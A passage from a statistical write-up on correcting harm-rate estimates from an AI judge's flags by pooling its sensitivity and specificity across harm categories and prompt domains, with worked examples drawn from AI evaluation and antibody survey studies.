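### Category, domain and interaction

With a single pool, the estimate for self-harm content in medical questions depends as much on fraud in financial questions as on self-harm in financial questions. That wastes information if the judge is generally good at recognising self-harm or generally bad at medical questions. A model with crossed effects gives each category and each domain its own effect:

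logit(Se) = mean + category effect + domain effect + interaction

Each kind of effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with its own spread. The interaction is the effect specific to one cell after accounting for its category and domain. Specificity has an equation of the same form.

Gelman and Carpenter proposed a similar regression for infection rates. Their survey area had 1,856 combinations of sex, ethnicity, age group and postal code, and only 50 people had tested positive. They added effects for each characteristic instead of estimating every combination separately, and noted that interactions would improve the model.

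Suppose first that a judge's sensitivity has no interactions between harm category and prompt domain. Its sensitivity to violence is 0.85 in everyday conversation and 0.70 in medical questions, a drop of 0.89 on the logit scale. Its sensitivity to self-harm in everyday conversation is 0.90, or 2.20 on the logit scale. Without any labels for self-harm in medical questions, the developer can subtract the same 0.89 to get 1.31, which is a sensitivity of 0.79.

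Interactions limit how precise such a prediction can be. Suppose that labels from many other cells determine the category and domain effects exactly, and that these effects again predict a sensitivity of 0.79. If the interactions have a spread of 0.5, the cell's true sensitivity has a 95% chance of being between 0.58 and 0.91. Only labels from the cell itself can narrow this range, because the interaction is specific to that cell.

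The interaction spread therefore limits the pool strength. For a sensitivity near 0.85 and a spread of 0.3, the developer can learn at most as much from the rest of the row and column as from about 90 harmful labels in the cell itself. With a spread of 0.6, the limit is a little over 20 labels, so knowing the cell's category and domain adds almost nothing compared with using the single pool with κ = 20.

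Estimating the interaction spread is difficult because it needs several well-labelled cells in the same rows and columns, and a grid with about ten harmful labels in total has none. One alternative is to leave the interactions out. Kline and colleagues did this in Ohio, where too few people had been infected to fit an effect for every combination of region and demographic group. They assumed that the groups' infection rates ranked in the same order in every region. Leaving the interaction out of a judge's sensitivity works in the same way. The intervals for cells with no labels are then narrow because of the assumption, not because of data.

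There is some reason to doubt it for AI judges. In their audit, Schwinn and colleagues found an interaction in which the effect of prompt type depended on which model had written the response.

The twelve-cell grid is also limited by having only three domains. The model has to estimate the spread of the domain effects from three values, so the estimate depends largely on the hyperprior.

### When sensitivity and specificity move together

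The model so far estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, but a cell's specificity may carry information about its sensitivity. This would be useful because a random sample usually contains many harmless outputs and very few harmful ones.

Sensitivity and specificity can be correlated across cells for two reasons. The judge may apply a stricter threshold in some cells and flag more outputs there, both harmful and harmless. That raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, which makes the correlation negative. Some domains are also easier to judge, for example because harmful and harmless answers look very different. That raises both rates and makes the correlation positive.

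A standard model from medical statistics separates the two. In its simplest form, each cell has an accuracy and a strictness:

logit(Se) = accuracy/2 + strictness

logit(Sp) = accuracy/2 − strictness

If accuracy and strictness vary independently between cells, the covariance between the logits of sensitivity and specificity is one quarter of the variance of accuracy, minus the full variance of strictness. Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015) give this formula in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*. With a standard deviation of 1 for accuracy, the correlation between the logits is +0.47 if the standard deviation of strictness is 0.3, and −0.18 if it is 0.6.

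A developer who assumes the wrong sign for the correlation moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a cell has enough harmless labels to show that its specificity is 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the typical cell. If the correlation is +0.5 and both rates have the same spread on the logit scale, the model lowers its prediction for the cell's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.81. If the correlation is −0.5, the model raises the prediction to 0.88.

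Medical evidence doesn't settle whether to expect a positive or negative correlation between sensitivity and specificity. Guo, Riebler and Rue (2015), in *Bayesian bivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic test studies with interpretable priors*, drew on two surveys covering 111 published meta-analyses of medical tests. About half of the estimated correlations were negative. The most common values were around −0.2 and few were above 0.4, so the paper suggested priors centred on −0.2. But a 2026 meta-analysis of AI systems that look for lesions in dental scans, *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, found a correlation of +0.62 across only seven studies and attributed it to some systems being better on both measures.

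A prior centred on −0.2 may not suit an AI judge. Medical studies of the same test can use different cut-offs, while a developer normally runs one judge with the same instructions in every cell, so strictness should vary less. However, what the judge treats as harmful may still match the experts' view more closely in some categories than in others. In the five harm domains that Timm and colleagues tested, the correlation between the observed sensitivities and specificities is about −0.2, but with so few domains the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.9 to 0.8, which is too wide a range to show whether the prior is suitable.

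Twelve cells may be too few to estimate the correlation between sensitivity and specificity reliably. Takwoingi and colleagues simulated sets of 5, 10 and 20 studies and found that models with a correlation often estimated it as exactly −1 or +1 because there was too little data. When such a model fails, they recommend fitting sensitivity and specificity separately. Their models had no priors, and a prior that makes extreme correlations unlikely would prevent the most extreme estimates. Gelman and Carpenter suggest placing the priors on accuracy and on the trade-off between the two rates, because these are easier to reason about than a correlation.

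### How the choice of outputs changes the likelihood

The first lines of the model assume that experts label a random sample of outputs. If the developer chooses the outputs in another way, the likelihood (the probability of the observed counts for given values of the unknown rates) changes.

| Outputs that experts label | Distribution of the counts | Direct evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of n | Harmful: Binomial(n, π). Flagged among harmful: Binomial(h, Se). Unflagged among harmless: Binomial(g, Sp) | Harm rate, Se and Sp |
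| Chosen numbers of harmful and harmless outputs | Flagged among harmful: Binomial(h, Se). Unflagged among harmless: Binomial(g, Sp) | Se and Sp |
| Chosen numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs | Harmful among flagged: Binomial(n₁, PPV). Harmless among unflagged: Binomial(n₀, NPV) | Predictive values |
| Flagged outputs only | Harmful among flagged: Binomial(n₁, PPV) | PPV |

The second row applies when a developer already has a collection of outputs known to be harmful or harmless, like the blood samples of known status in Gelman and Carpenter's studies. The proportion of harmful outputs in such a collection depends on how someone assembled it, so the developer can't use it to estimate the harm rate.

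The third row is attractive because harmful outputs are much more common among those the judge flagged. It requires two new quantities. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of unflagged outputs that are truly harmless. Both follow from the rates already in the model:

PPV = π·Se / p

NPV = (1 − π)·Sp / (1 − p)

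Using the formulas for a random sample here would be a serious mistake. In the earlier cell, 311 of 600 flagged outputs and 55 of 9,400 unflagged ones were harmful, so the judge's sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.97. If experts label 20 flagged and 20 unflagged outputs, they will find, on average, about 10.4 harmful outputs in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Nearly all the harmful outputs in this sample are flagged because the developer picked so many flagged ones, so the sensitivity appears to be 0.99 and the specificity 0.67. Putting these figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of −40%.

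The same labels are useful with the right likelihood. The model still pools sensitivity and specificity across cells, then calculates each cell's PPV and NPV from them and the cell's harm rate. Pooling PPV and NPV directly would work less well, because they change with the harm rate even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) contains an example of this design. For one of its judges, human raters checked 69 responses, up to 12 from each of six groups defined by the experimental setting and the judge's verdict. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy on this sample, because accuracy would mostly reflect how many responses of each kind the researchers had picked. That choice doesn't distort precision (PPV) within a group, but it does distort sensitivity unless the analyst weights the groups by their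 true sizes.

Choosing outputs by verdict still leaves the judge's misses hard to find. In the example, experts would have to read about 170 unflagged outputs to find a harmful one.

If experts read only flagged outputs, as in the last row, they can estimate that about 52% of the flags in the example are correct, which means that 3.1% of all outputs are both flagged and harmful. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the harm rate, which is 3.7% if the sensitivity is 0.85 and 6.2% if it is 0.50. The cell's own data can't distinguish these two cases, so the model's estimate of the sensitivity comes from the pool of cells.

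A subtler problem arises when the chance of selecting an output depends on something else, such as a risk score. Se and Sp are averages over all the outputs in a cell, some of which are harder to judge than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform that weights content by how many people see it. If its labelling model makes more errors on widely seen or high-risk content, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for the weighted total, and so will any Rogan–Gladen correction that uses them. Estimates of Se and Sp for a cell will also be wrong if a developer's labels over-represent the easy outputs. The developer can avoid this by labelling a random sample of outputs from each cell, or by weighting the labels to account for each output's chance of being sampled.

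### What unlabelled flags add

The judge's own flags also help to estimate its error rates, even in cells without labels. False alarms make up a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp) of the cell's outputs, and they can't outnumber the flags they belong to. This gives an upper limit on the false positive rate:

1 − Sp ≤ p / (1 − π)

In the earlier cell, where a flag rate of 2% led to a negative estimate of the harm rate, the limit is 2% if the cell contains no harm. The developer doesn't know the harm rate, but it has little effect on the limit. If experts read 40 random outputs and find nothing harmful, the harm rate is probably below 7.2%, and at 7.2% the limit is only 2.2%. If the judge flags harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones, the limit is the flag rate, whatever the harm rate.

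This is a lot of information compared with what the pool provides. In the pool, Beta(97, 3), about two thirds of cells have a false positive rate above 2%, and the flags rule out all of those values for this cell. The limit is precise because, with 10,000 outputs, the flag rate has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points.

The share of outputs the judge flags in a cell also affects the pool. If the judge flags fewer than 1% of outputs in most of the twelve cells, its typical specificity must be above 0.97. The model will then move the centre of the pool upwards, which raises the specificity estimates in the other cells too.

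Flags are much less informative about sensitivity. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags either, so Se ≤ p/π, but when harm is rare this limit is usually above 1, so it rules nothing out. Flags also can't separate harm from false alarms. A flag rate of 2% could come from a false positive rate of 2% and no harm, or from a sensitivity of 0.85, a harm rate of 2.4% and no false alarms. Gelman and Carpenter make the same point about positive tests, which is why their model needs outside information about the test's accuracy.

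A high flag rate barely limits specificity. If the judge flags 30% of a cell, its false positive rate could be 30% or close to zero.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Hierarchical models are well established in the natural and social sciences, but *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that they are still largely absent from AI evaluation. Most existing uses in AI evaluation pool something other than a judge's sensitivity and specificity.

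The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published software for fitting hierarchical models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *HiBayES*. It treats the number of questions a language model answers correctly as binomial and pools the success rates across subjects and the narrower topics within them. They designed it for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 results each. According to the institute's summary of *HiBayES*, the method also handled tasks that models always or never solved. Such tasks resemble a cell where the judge caught the only harmful output.

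A developer could fit a judge's sensitivity with the same kind of model by counting a flag on a harmful output as a success. HiBayES nests each topic within one subject, but a harm category such as fraud appears in every prompt domain, so the developer would need to use crossed effects instead. The developer would also have to add the line for unlabelled flags, because a model of success rates does not estimate a harm rate.

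Tests on benchmark scores are encouraging. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters* compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of measuring uncertainty. When it estimated how much extra reasoning helped on a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimate was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than one from resampling whole groups of results. The US standards agency NIST found that a closely related kind of model gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured the uncertainty more efficiently, but it required more assumptions. Llewellyn and Gray's model, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, clusters prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of text) instead of using groups fixed in advance. It reduced the average error in measures of resistance to adversarial prompts by between 4% and 73%. All three results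 concern the performance of the model under test, so they don't show that pooling works for the errors of its judge.

The institute has also published models of the graders. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models scores from 1 to 10 given by several people and several AI judges. The model estimates each grader's tendency to score high or low, and pools it towards the average for the grader's type, human or AI. Other versions include interactions, for example between the grader and the language model that wrote the answer, to detect judges that favour their own family of models.

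These interactions are the closest equivalent to a judge whose accuracy differs between cells, but Dubois and colleagues estimated each combination of grader and language model independently, without pooling. The term they did pool measures a grader's leniency, not its accuracy. If a developer flagged every answer below a certain score, a harsher grader would catch more harmful outputs but also raise more false alarms. All their data were simulated to demonstrate the method.

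In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) estimated the sensitivity and specificity of automated judges by comparing them with human verdicts on answers to factual questions. They call their model hierarchical, but it doesn't pool error rates. Each judge's error rates have a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, which carries only as much weight as two labels and doesn't depend on the other judges' results. Pooling may be rare partly because it requires human labels. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed published work and found that, of 61 papers that relied on automated judges, only 14 checked them against people.

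The proposal nearest to pooling across cells comes from Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*. It corrects scores from 1 to 5 with a straight line:

human score = α + β × judge score

Each rubric (a set of scoring instructions) has its own α and β, and the model pools both across rubrics. Morandi argues that this can give a new rubric a usable correction even with only five human scores. If the slope β is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores are almost unrelated to human scores, and Morandi advises investigating the judge's instructions instead of correcting its scores. The same advice applies when a judge's Youden's J is close to zero.

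Morandi's experiments used a single rubric and fixed the priors on α and β in advance, so they didn't test whether labels from one rubric improve the correction for another. They simulated the judge by distorting GPT-4 scores, and used GPT-4 scores in place of human ones. With 100 labelled examples, the straight-line correction removed nearly all of the judge's average error, which shows that it works for a single rubric when the distortion is mild.

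## In a cell with few expert labels, how much of the corrected harm rate comes from the other cells?

In one example cell, the judge flagged 120 of 2,000 outputs, a flag rate of 6%. Experts labelled 40 of the 2,000 outputs, chosen at random, and found 38 harmless and two harmful. The judge had flagged three of the harmless outputs and one of the harmful ones. For the other cells, the developer has the same two pools as before, Beta(97, 3) for specificity and Beta(17, 3) for sensitivity.

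The developer can correct the flag rate with error rates from the cell's own labels, from the pools alone, or from both together:

| | Specificity | Sensitivity | Flags expected if no output were harmful | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 35/38 = 92.1% | 1/2 = 50% | 158 | −4.5% |
| Partial pooling | 132/138 = 95.7% | 18/22 = 81.8% | 87 | 2.1% |
| Pool means alone | 97.0% | 85.0% | 60 | 3.7% |

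The cell's own labels imply an impossible harm rate. At the false alarm rate in those labels, the judge would have raised about 158 flags even if the cell had no harm, but it raised only 120. The three false alarms are probably bad luck, since a judge with a specificity of 0.97 would flag three or more of 38 harmless outputs about 10% of the time.

With partial pooling, the other cells supply 72% of the specificity estimate (the equivalent of 100 labels, against the cell's own 38) and 91% of the sensitivity estimate (20 against 2). Neither figure is their share of the corrected harm rate, because that rate is a ratio computed from the two error rates, not an average of them. Pooling one error rate at a time is more informative. If the developer pools only the sensitivity and keeps the cell's own specificity, the corrected rate is −2.6%, which is impossible. Pooling only the specificity gives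 3.6%. The other cells' specificity therefore makes the corrected rate possible, and their sensitivity then changes its size.

The cell's own labels still matter a good deal. If the judge had flagged two of the 38 harmless outputs instead of three, the partially pooled harm rate would be 3.0%, and with four it would be 1.2%. One expert's verdict on one output can raise or lower this rate by more than 40%, even though the pool has most of the weight. The verdicts on harmful outputs have much less effect. The rate would be 2.3% if the judge had missed both harmful outputs and 2.0% if it had caught both.

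### Why specificity moves the harm rate more than sensitivity

We can calculate how strongly the harm rate depends on each error rate. Start with the Rogan–Gladen correction, multiplied out:

π(Se + Sp − 1) = p + Sp − 1

Now increase Sp slightly and keep everything else fixed. The right side grows by the same amount as Sp. The left side grows for two reasons, because π changes and because the bracket gets larger. Setting the two sides equal gives

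(∂π/∂Sp)(Se + Sp − 1) + π = 1, so ∂π/∂Sp = (1 − π) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If Se increases instead, the right side doesn't change:

(∂π/∂Se)(Se + Sp − 1) + π = 0, so ∂π/∂Se = −π / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the partially pooled estimates, Se + Sp − 1 is 0.775, so the corrected harm rate rises by 1.26 percentage points for each one-point increase in specificity (Sp) and falls by 0.03 points for each one-point increase in sensitivity (Se). A one-point change in specificity therefore has 46 times as much effect as a one-point change in sensitivity. That ratio is (1 − π)/π, the number of harmless outputs for each harmful one.

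At a specificity of 95.7%, about 85 of the 120 flags are false alarms and 35 are correct. Dividing 35 by the sensitivity of 0.818 gives an estimate of 43 harmful outputs, or 2.1% of 2,000. If the specificity were one point lower, about 20 more flags would be false alarms, leaving 15 correct flags instead of 35. If the sensitivity were one point lower, the estimate would rise by only about half an output.

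Sensitivity has a proportional effect on the corrected harm rate, π. The slope of π with respect to sensitivity, divided by π, is −1/(Se + Sp − 1), which does not depend on π. One extra point of sensitivity therefore lowers the corrected rate by about 1.3% of its value, whether that value is 2% or 20%. The same holds for larger errors. If the judge's true sensitivity is 50% instead of 82%, the corrected rate is 3.6% instead of 2.1%, or 1.7 times as high. By contrast, a specificity of 94% instead of 95.7% would reduce the corrected rate to zero.

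A developer who wants to know whether a cell's harm rate is 1% or 4% therefore relies mostly on the specificity pool. Sensitivity matters more as harm becomes more common. At a harm rate of 40%, the slopes are 0.77 for specificity and −0.52 for sensitivity. Sensitivity is also usually less certain, because experts have seen fewer harmful outputs.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The slopes also show how much each estimate adds to the uncertainty of the harm rate. Lee and colleagues give a standard approximation for the variance of the corrected rate without pooling. It multiplies each input's standard error by its slope, squares the results and adds them, assuming the inputs' errors are independent. With pooling, the standard errors of specificity and sensitivity are replaced by the standard deviations of their pooled distributions, Beta(132, 6) and Beta(18, 4). The flag rate has a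 slope of 1/(Se + Sp − 1).

| Source | Uncertainty in the input (points) | Slope | Contribution to the harm rate (points) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.7 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Flag rate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Sensitivity | 8.0 | −0.03 | 0.2 | 1% |

The combined standard error is 2.3 points, about the size of the estimate itself. Without pooling, the same approximation gives roughly 12 points.

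Sensitivity is by far the least certain input, but it adds almost nothing to the standard error of the corrected harm rate. If experts labelled 100 more harmless outputs and found the same error rate, the standard error would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 points. If they labelled 100 more harmful outputs, it would fall by about 0.01 points, and they would have to read almost 5,000 outputs to find that many.

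Researchers planning antibody surveys have reached the same conclusion. In *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen by reducing uncertainty*, Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) worked out how to divide 1,000 tests between people in the survey and samples of known status. For an infection rate of 15%, they found that about a third of the tests should go to samples of known status, with at least twice as many uninfected samples as infected ones. Checking specificity matters more when infection is rarer.

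Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels between harmful and harmless outputs needs care when harm is rare, because it substitutes the flag rate for the harm rate. For this cell, the rule recommends about eight harmless labels for each harmful one. Most of the flags here are false alarms, so the flag rate is almost three times the corrected harm rate. Using the corrected rate instead gives a ratio of about 22 to 1, though neither ratio takes the pools into account.

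The 38 harmless labels lowered the specificity estimate from 97.0% in the pool to 95.7%, but its standard deviation stayed at 1.7 points. More labels would normally reduce the standard deviation, but these also moved the estimate further from 100%, where a rate has more room to vary.

### What a joint fit adds

All the figures so far are plug-in estimates, meaning the developer estimates the error rates and then puts them into the correction formula. This method leaves out two pieces of information that the full hierarchical model uses.

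The unlabelled flags put an upper limit on the false positive rate. If the developer drew error rates from the pooled distributions and corrected the flag rate with each draw, about one draw in six would exceed this limit and give a negative harm rate. A joint fit gives false positive rates above the limit very little weight, which raises the specificity estimate.

Larremore and colleagues illustrate this with a test that gave the right result on 95 of 100 uninfected samples. Those samples alone give a mean specificity of 94.1%. In their hypothetical survey, only 10 of 1,000 people tested positive, although a 5% false positive rate would produce about 50 positives even if no one were infected. Fitting the survey and the test samples together raised the mean specificity to 96.1%.

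The expert labels also give direct evidence of the cell's harm rate. Experts found two of the 40 randomly chosen outputs harmful, which suggests a rate of about 5%, although the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. The plug-in correction uses these two outputs only to estimate sensitivity.

If the true harm rate is 2.1%, counting the harmful outputs among 40 randomly sampled, expert-labeled outputs gives a standard error of 2.3 points, the same as the partially pooled correction. Without pooling, the correction would be less precise than the count. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge corrected with a given number of labels is more precise than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met those conditions.

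Using both pieces of information makes a large difference to this cell. With the two pools held fixed and a uniform prior on the harm rate, a joint fit gives approximately:

| | Specificity | Harm rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, partial pooling | 95.7% | 2.1% | 2.3 |
| Joint fit | 96.7% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The 95% interval from the joint fit is roughly 1% to 6%. If the fit used the flags but not the share of harmful labels, the estimate would be about 2.9%. The uniform prior also raises the result a little, because it treats harm rates of 1% and 50% as equally likely. A developer with good reason to expect harm to be rare should use a prior that favours low rates.

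Chen and colleagues compared a joint fit with the Rogan–Gladen correction on real judge data, using about 41 to 49 labels at a time. The joint fit found the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explained all the data. Its 90% intervals were between 0.27 and 0.30 wide, about a third of the width of the Rogan–Gladen intervals. Both methods' intervals contained the true value at least about as often as they should. However, the judges were poor and the true rates were close to 50%. At such rates, that many labels alone, without a judge, would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so most of the improvement came from using the human labels directly.

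Joint fits also work better when the plug-in formula gives impossible rates. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million surveys with imperfect tests. In 4% of them, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave a rate below 0% or above 100%. Replacing these results with 0% or 100% left lopsided errors, while the errors of the joint Bayesian estimate were spread roughly evenly around zero.

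The approximation used to split the standard error is also unreliable near zero. For this cell, the interval of two standard errors either way runs from about −2.5% to 6.7%, but a harm rate can't be negative. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (Baxter, 2020) shows, with the Santa Clara antibody survey, that cutting off the negative part doesn't fix the problem. The approximation put the county's infection rate between 1.74% and 3.88%. The full calculation gave 0.09% to 3.51%, because it included a second cluster of plausible values at zero, where nearly all the positive tests would be false.

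### Six positives and 594 negatives

An audit of a mental health chatbot provides a real example of very unequal label counts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Their judge flagged conversations with signs of suicide risk or self-harm anywhere in them, rather than harmful outputs from the chatbot, but the correction works the same way.

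The judge read each conversation four times and flagged it if it found such content in at least three of the readings. It flagged 482 of the 20,000 (2.4%). Clinicians who could not see the judge's verdicts then read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found relevant content in six. The judge had flagged all six and left 589 of the other 594 unflagged. Its sensitivity is therefore 100% (95% interval 54% to 100%), and its specificity is 99.2% (95% interval 98.1% to 99.7%).

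Suppose the developer treated these conversations as one more cell and used the same two pools as before:

| | Clinicians' labels | Pool weight | Estimate with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 (100%) | 77% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 (99.2%) | 14% | 98.8% |

Using the clinicians' labels alone, the corrected share of conversations with such content is 1.6%. Pooling only the sensitivity raises it to 1.8%, pooling only the specificity lowers it to 1.3%, and pooling both gives 1.4%. The specificity pool changes the estimate more than the sensitivity pool does, even though its weight is only 14%, compared with 77% for the sensitivity pool.

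This happens because false alarms are so rare in this cell. The clinicians' 594 labels contain only five, and the pool counts as 100 extra labels with three more. Adding the pool raises the estimated false positive rate from 0.8% to 1.2%, an increase of more than a third. If the judge really is more accurate on these conversations than elsewhere, that increase is an error, and 594 labels are not enough to remove it.

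Specificity also accounts for most of the uncertainty in the corrected share. The share would be 0.5% if specificity were at the lower end of the clinicians' interval and 2.1% if it were at the upper end. A sensitivity of 54% would give a share of 2.9%, but a value that low is very unlikely given the pool. With both pools, specificity contributes about 0.5 percentage points to the standard error and sensitivity about 0.1.

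The direct count again compares well with the correction. Six conversations in 600 is 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, slightly smaller than the correction's.

Stamatis and colleagues also divided by sensitivity to allow for cases that the judge missed. Clinicians had found three conversations about self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources, so the corrected count is three at a sensitivity of 100% and about 5.5 at the lower limit of 54%. With the pooled estimate of 88.5%, it would be 3.4. This correction assumes that the judge detects such failures as easily as other conversations about self-harm. That assumption can't be tested on the clinicians' sample, because the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six positive conversations.

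### How to report the pool's contribution

A reader who sees only "2.1%" for the sparse cell can't tell that the cell's own labels gave a negative rate. The simplest fix is to print the three estimates side by side with their standard errors: −4.5% (about 12 points) with no pooling, 2.1% (2.3 points) with partial pooling, and 3.7% (2.1 points) from the pools alone. The negative value should stay negative because, together with its large standard error, it shows how little we can learn from the cell's own labels. If the developer fits the full model, that model's estimate should be printed too.

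The estimate from the pools alone should come from a fit that leaves out the cell's own labels. Otherwise the cell is partly compared with itself, because its labels helped estimate the pools. This matters most for sensitivity, because a cell's two harmful labels may be a fifth of all the harmful labels in the grid.

The developer should report the pool weights with the label counts behind them. Here, the specificity estimate uses 38 expert labels from the cell and a pool worth 100 labels, while the sensitivity estimate uses two expert labels and a pool worth 20. In a joint fit, the weights slightly overstate the pool's influence on the specificity estimate, because the judge's flags on unlabelled items also inform that estimate.

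A pool weight doesn't measure how much pooling changed the result. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, separate the amount of information in a prior from its effect on the results from a particular dataset, and show that the effect can vary greatly between datasets. In the sparse cell, for example, the pool weight is 72% whether there are three false alarms or one. With three, pooling the specificity moves the harm rate from −2.6% to 2.1%, if the sensitivity is already pooled. With one, the cell's own specificity would be 97.4%, close to the pool's mean, and pooling it would move the harm rate only from 4.3% to 3.9%.

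For the grid as a whole, a developer can report the pooling factor proposed by Gelman and Pardoe, in *Bayesian Measures of Explained Variance and Pooling in Multilevel (Hierarchical) Models*. It summarises how strongly a model pulls a whole set of estimates together. For specificity, let εⱼ be the difference between cell j's value and the pool's mean, both on the logit scale. The pooling factor is

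λ = 1 − (variance across cells of the average εⱼ) / (average variance across cells of εⱼ)

The developer calculates both parts from the draws that a program such as Stan produces. The numerator is the variance of the twelve cells' average ε, where each average is taken over all the draws. The denominator is the variance of the twelve ε values within each draw, averaged over the draws.

λ is close to 1 when the labels carry little information about individual cells, because each cell's ε is then positive in some draws and negative in others, and averages close to zero. It is close to 0 when every cell has plenty of labels, because each cell's ε is then nearly the same in every draw. Suppose the variance of ε across cells within a draw averages 0.42, a between-cell spread of 0.65, and the twelve cells' average ε values have a variance of 0.12. Then λ is 1 − 0.12/0.42, or 0.71. Gelman and Pardoe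 suggest 0.5 as a reference point, above which the estimates depend more on the pool than on each group's own data.

The pooling factor doesn't require a separate estimate for each cell, so the developer can calculate it even when some cells have no harmful labels and therefore no sensitivity estimate of their own. The developer should calculate it separately for sensitivity and specificity, because a single figure would hide the difference between 72% and 91%.

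A high pooling factor is not necessarily a bad sign. Gelman and Pardoe calculated the factor for radon measurements from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. The factor for counties was 0.54 in a simple model and rose to 0.78 when they added whether the measurement came from a basement and how much uranium was in the county's soil. The second model pooled more because it pulled each county towards a prediction based on its own soil instead of a statewide average. Adding category and domain effects to a model of judge accuracy could raise the pooling factor in the same way.

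Breheny warns, in lecture notes on Bayesian modelling, that measures like the pooling factor λ are harder to extend beyond linear models with normal errors, and a model of flag counts isn't one of those. Calculated on the logit scale, λ describes the cells' specificities but not the harm rates that depend on them. It is also an average over cells, so it can be low when eleven cells have hundreds of labels each and the twelfth depends almost entirely on the pool. Each cell's own pool weight is therefore still needed.

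## What determines how strongly the cells are pooled?

The examples so far used fixed pool strengths of 100 for specificity and 20 for sensitivity. A hierarchical model instead derives them from the between-cell spread, and a larger spread gives weaker pooling. The model estimates the spread from how much the observed error rates differ between cells, but with few cells or few labels, almost any spread fits the data. In that case, the hyperprior on the spread largely determines the pooling strength.

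### Variation beyond chance

Observed error rates differ between cells partly because the true rates differ and partly because each observed rate comes from a limited number of labels. The two sources add up:

variance of observed rates ≈ variance of true rates + average of m(1 − m)/n

Here m is the average rate and n is the number of relevant labels in a cell. The last term is binomial noise, which we can calculate and subtract. For a beta pool, what remains gives the pool strength:

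κ = m(1 − m) / (variance of true rates) − 1

The miss rates in the five harm domains of Timm and colleagues have a variance of 0.0068, of which noise accounts for 0.0037. The remaining 0.0031 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points in the true miss rates and a pool strength of about 57.

That figure is sensitive to a small number of labels. The same calculation gives 32 with the first round of labels, before reviewers rechecked the responses on which the judge and labeller disagreed. New verdicts on 18 of the 600 responses nearly doubled the estimated pooling strength. Sampling noise matters even more. An approximate 95% interval for κ runs from about 2, where the judge's sensitivity varies enormously between domains, to infinity, where it doesn't vary at all.

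To see what this means for each domain, we can apply the pool formula to the miss counts with two strengths from inside that interval, using the overall miss rate of 23.6% as the pool's mean:

| Domain | Missed | Observed miss rate | Estimate with κ = 20 | Estimate with κ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33.3% | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19.0% | 20.5% | 22.8% |
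| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11.4% | 15.2% | 21.4% |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 26.9% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 23.1% | 23.4% |

With weaker pooling (κ = 20), the judge's estimated miss rate for harmful responses is about twice as high in biology as in cyber. With stronger pooling (κ = 200), the two domains differ by only about four percentage points. The counts give little reason to prefer either value, since they are less than twice as probable under κ = 200 as under κ = 20.

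Pooling strength affects the corrected harm rate more when it is applied to false alarms. The judge flagged five of 66 harmless chemistry responses, against 2.3% of harmless responses overall. Chemistry's estimated false positive rate is 4.4% if the specificity pool counts as much as 100 labels, and 2.6% if it counts as much as 1,000. If the judge flags 6% of the outputs in a chemistry cell and has its overall sensitivity there, the corrected harm rate is 2.3% with the weaker pool and 4.6% with the stronger one. The false alarm counts are only about twice as probable under the weaker pool, which is weak evidence for choosing it.

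More labels per domain would help, but only up to a point, because the number of domains sets its own limit. Suppose a developer knew every cell's true error rate exactly, and the rates followed a normal distribution on the logit scale. The spread would still be uncertain:

| Cells | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
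| 12 | 0.7 to 1.7 |

### Three sensitivity studies in Santa Clara

The best-documented case of a hyperprior determining a result is the antibody survey that Bendavid and colleagues ran in Santa Clara County, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from places with known outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%.

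The result therefore depended heavily on how many of the 50 positives were real. Gelman and Carpenter first obtained an interval of 0 to 1.8% by completely pooling the validation data from the survey's original version.

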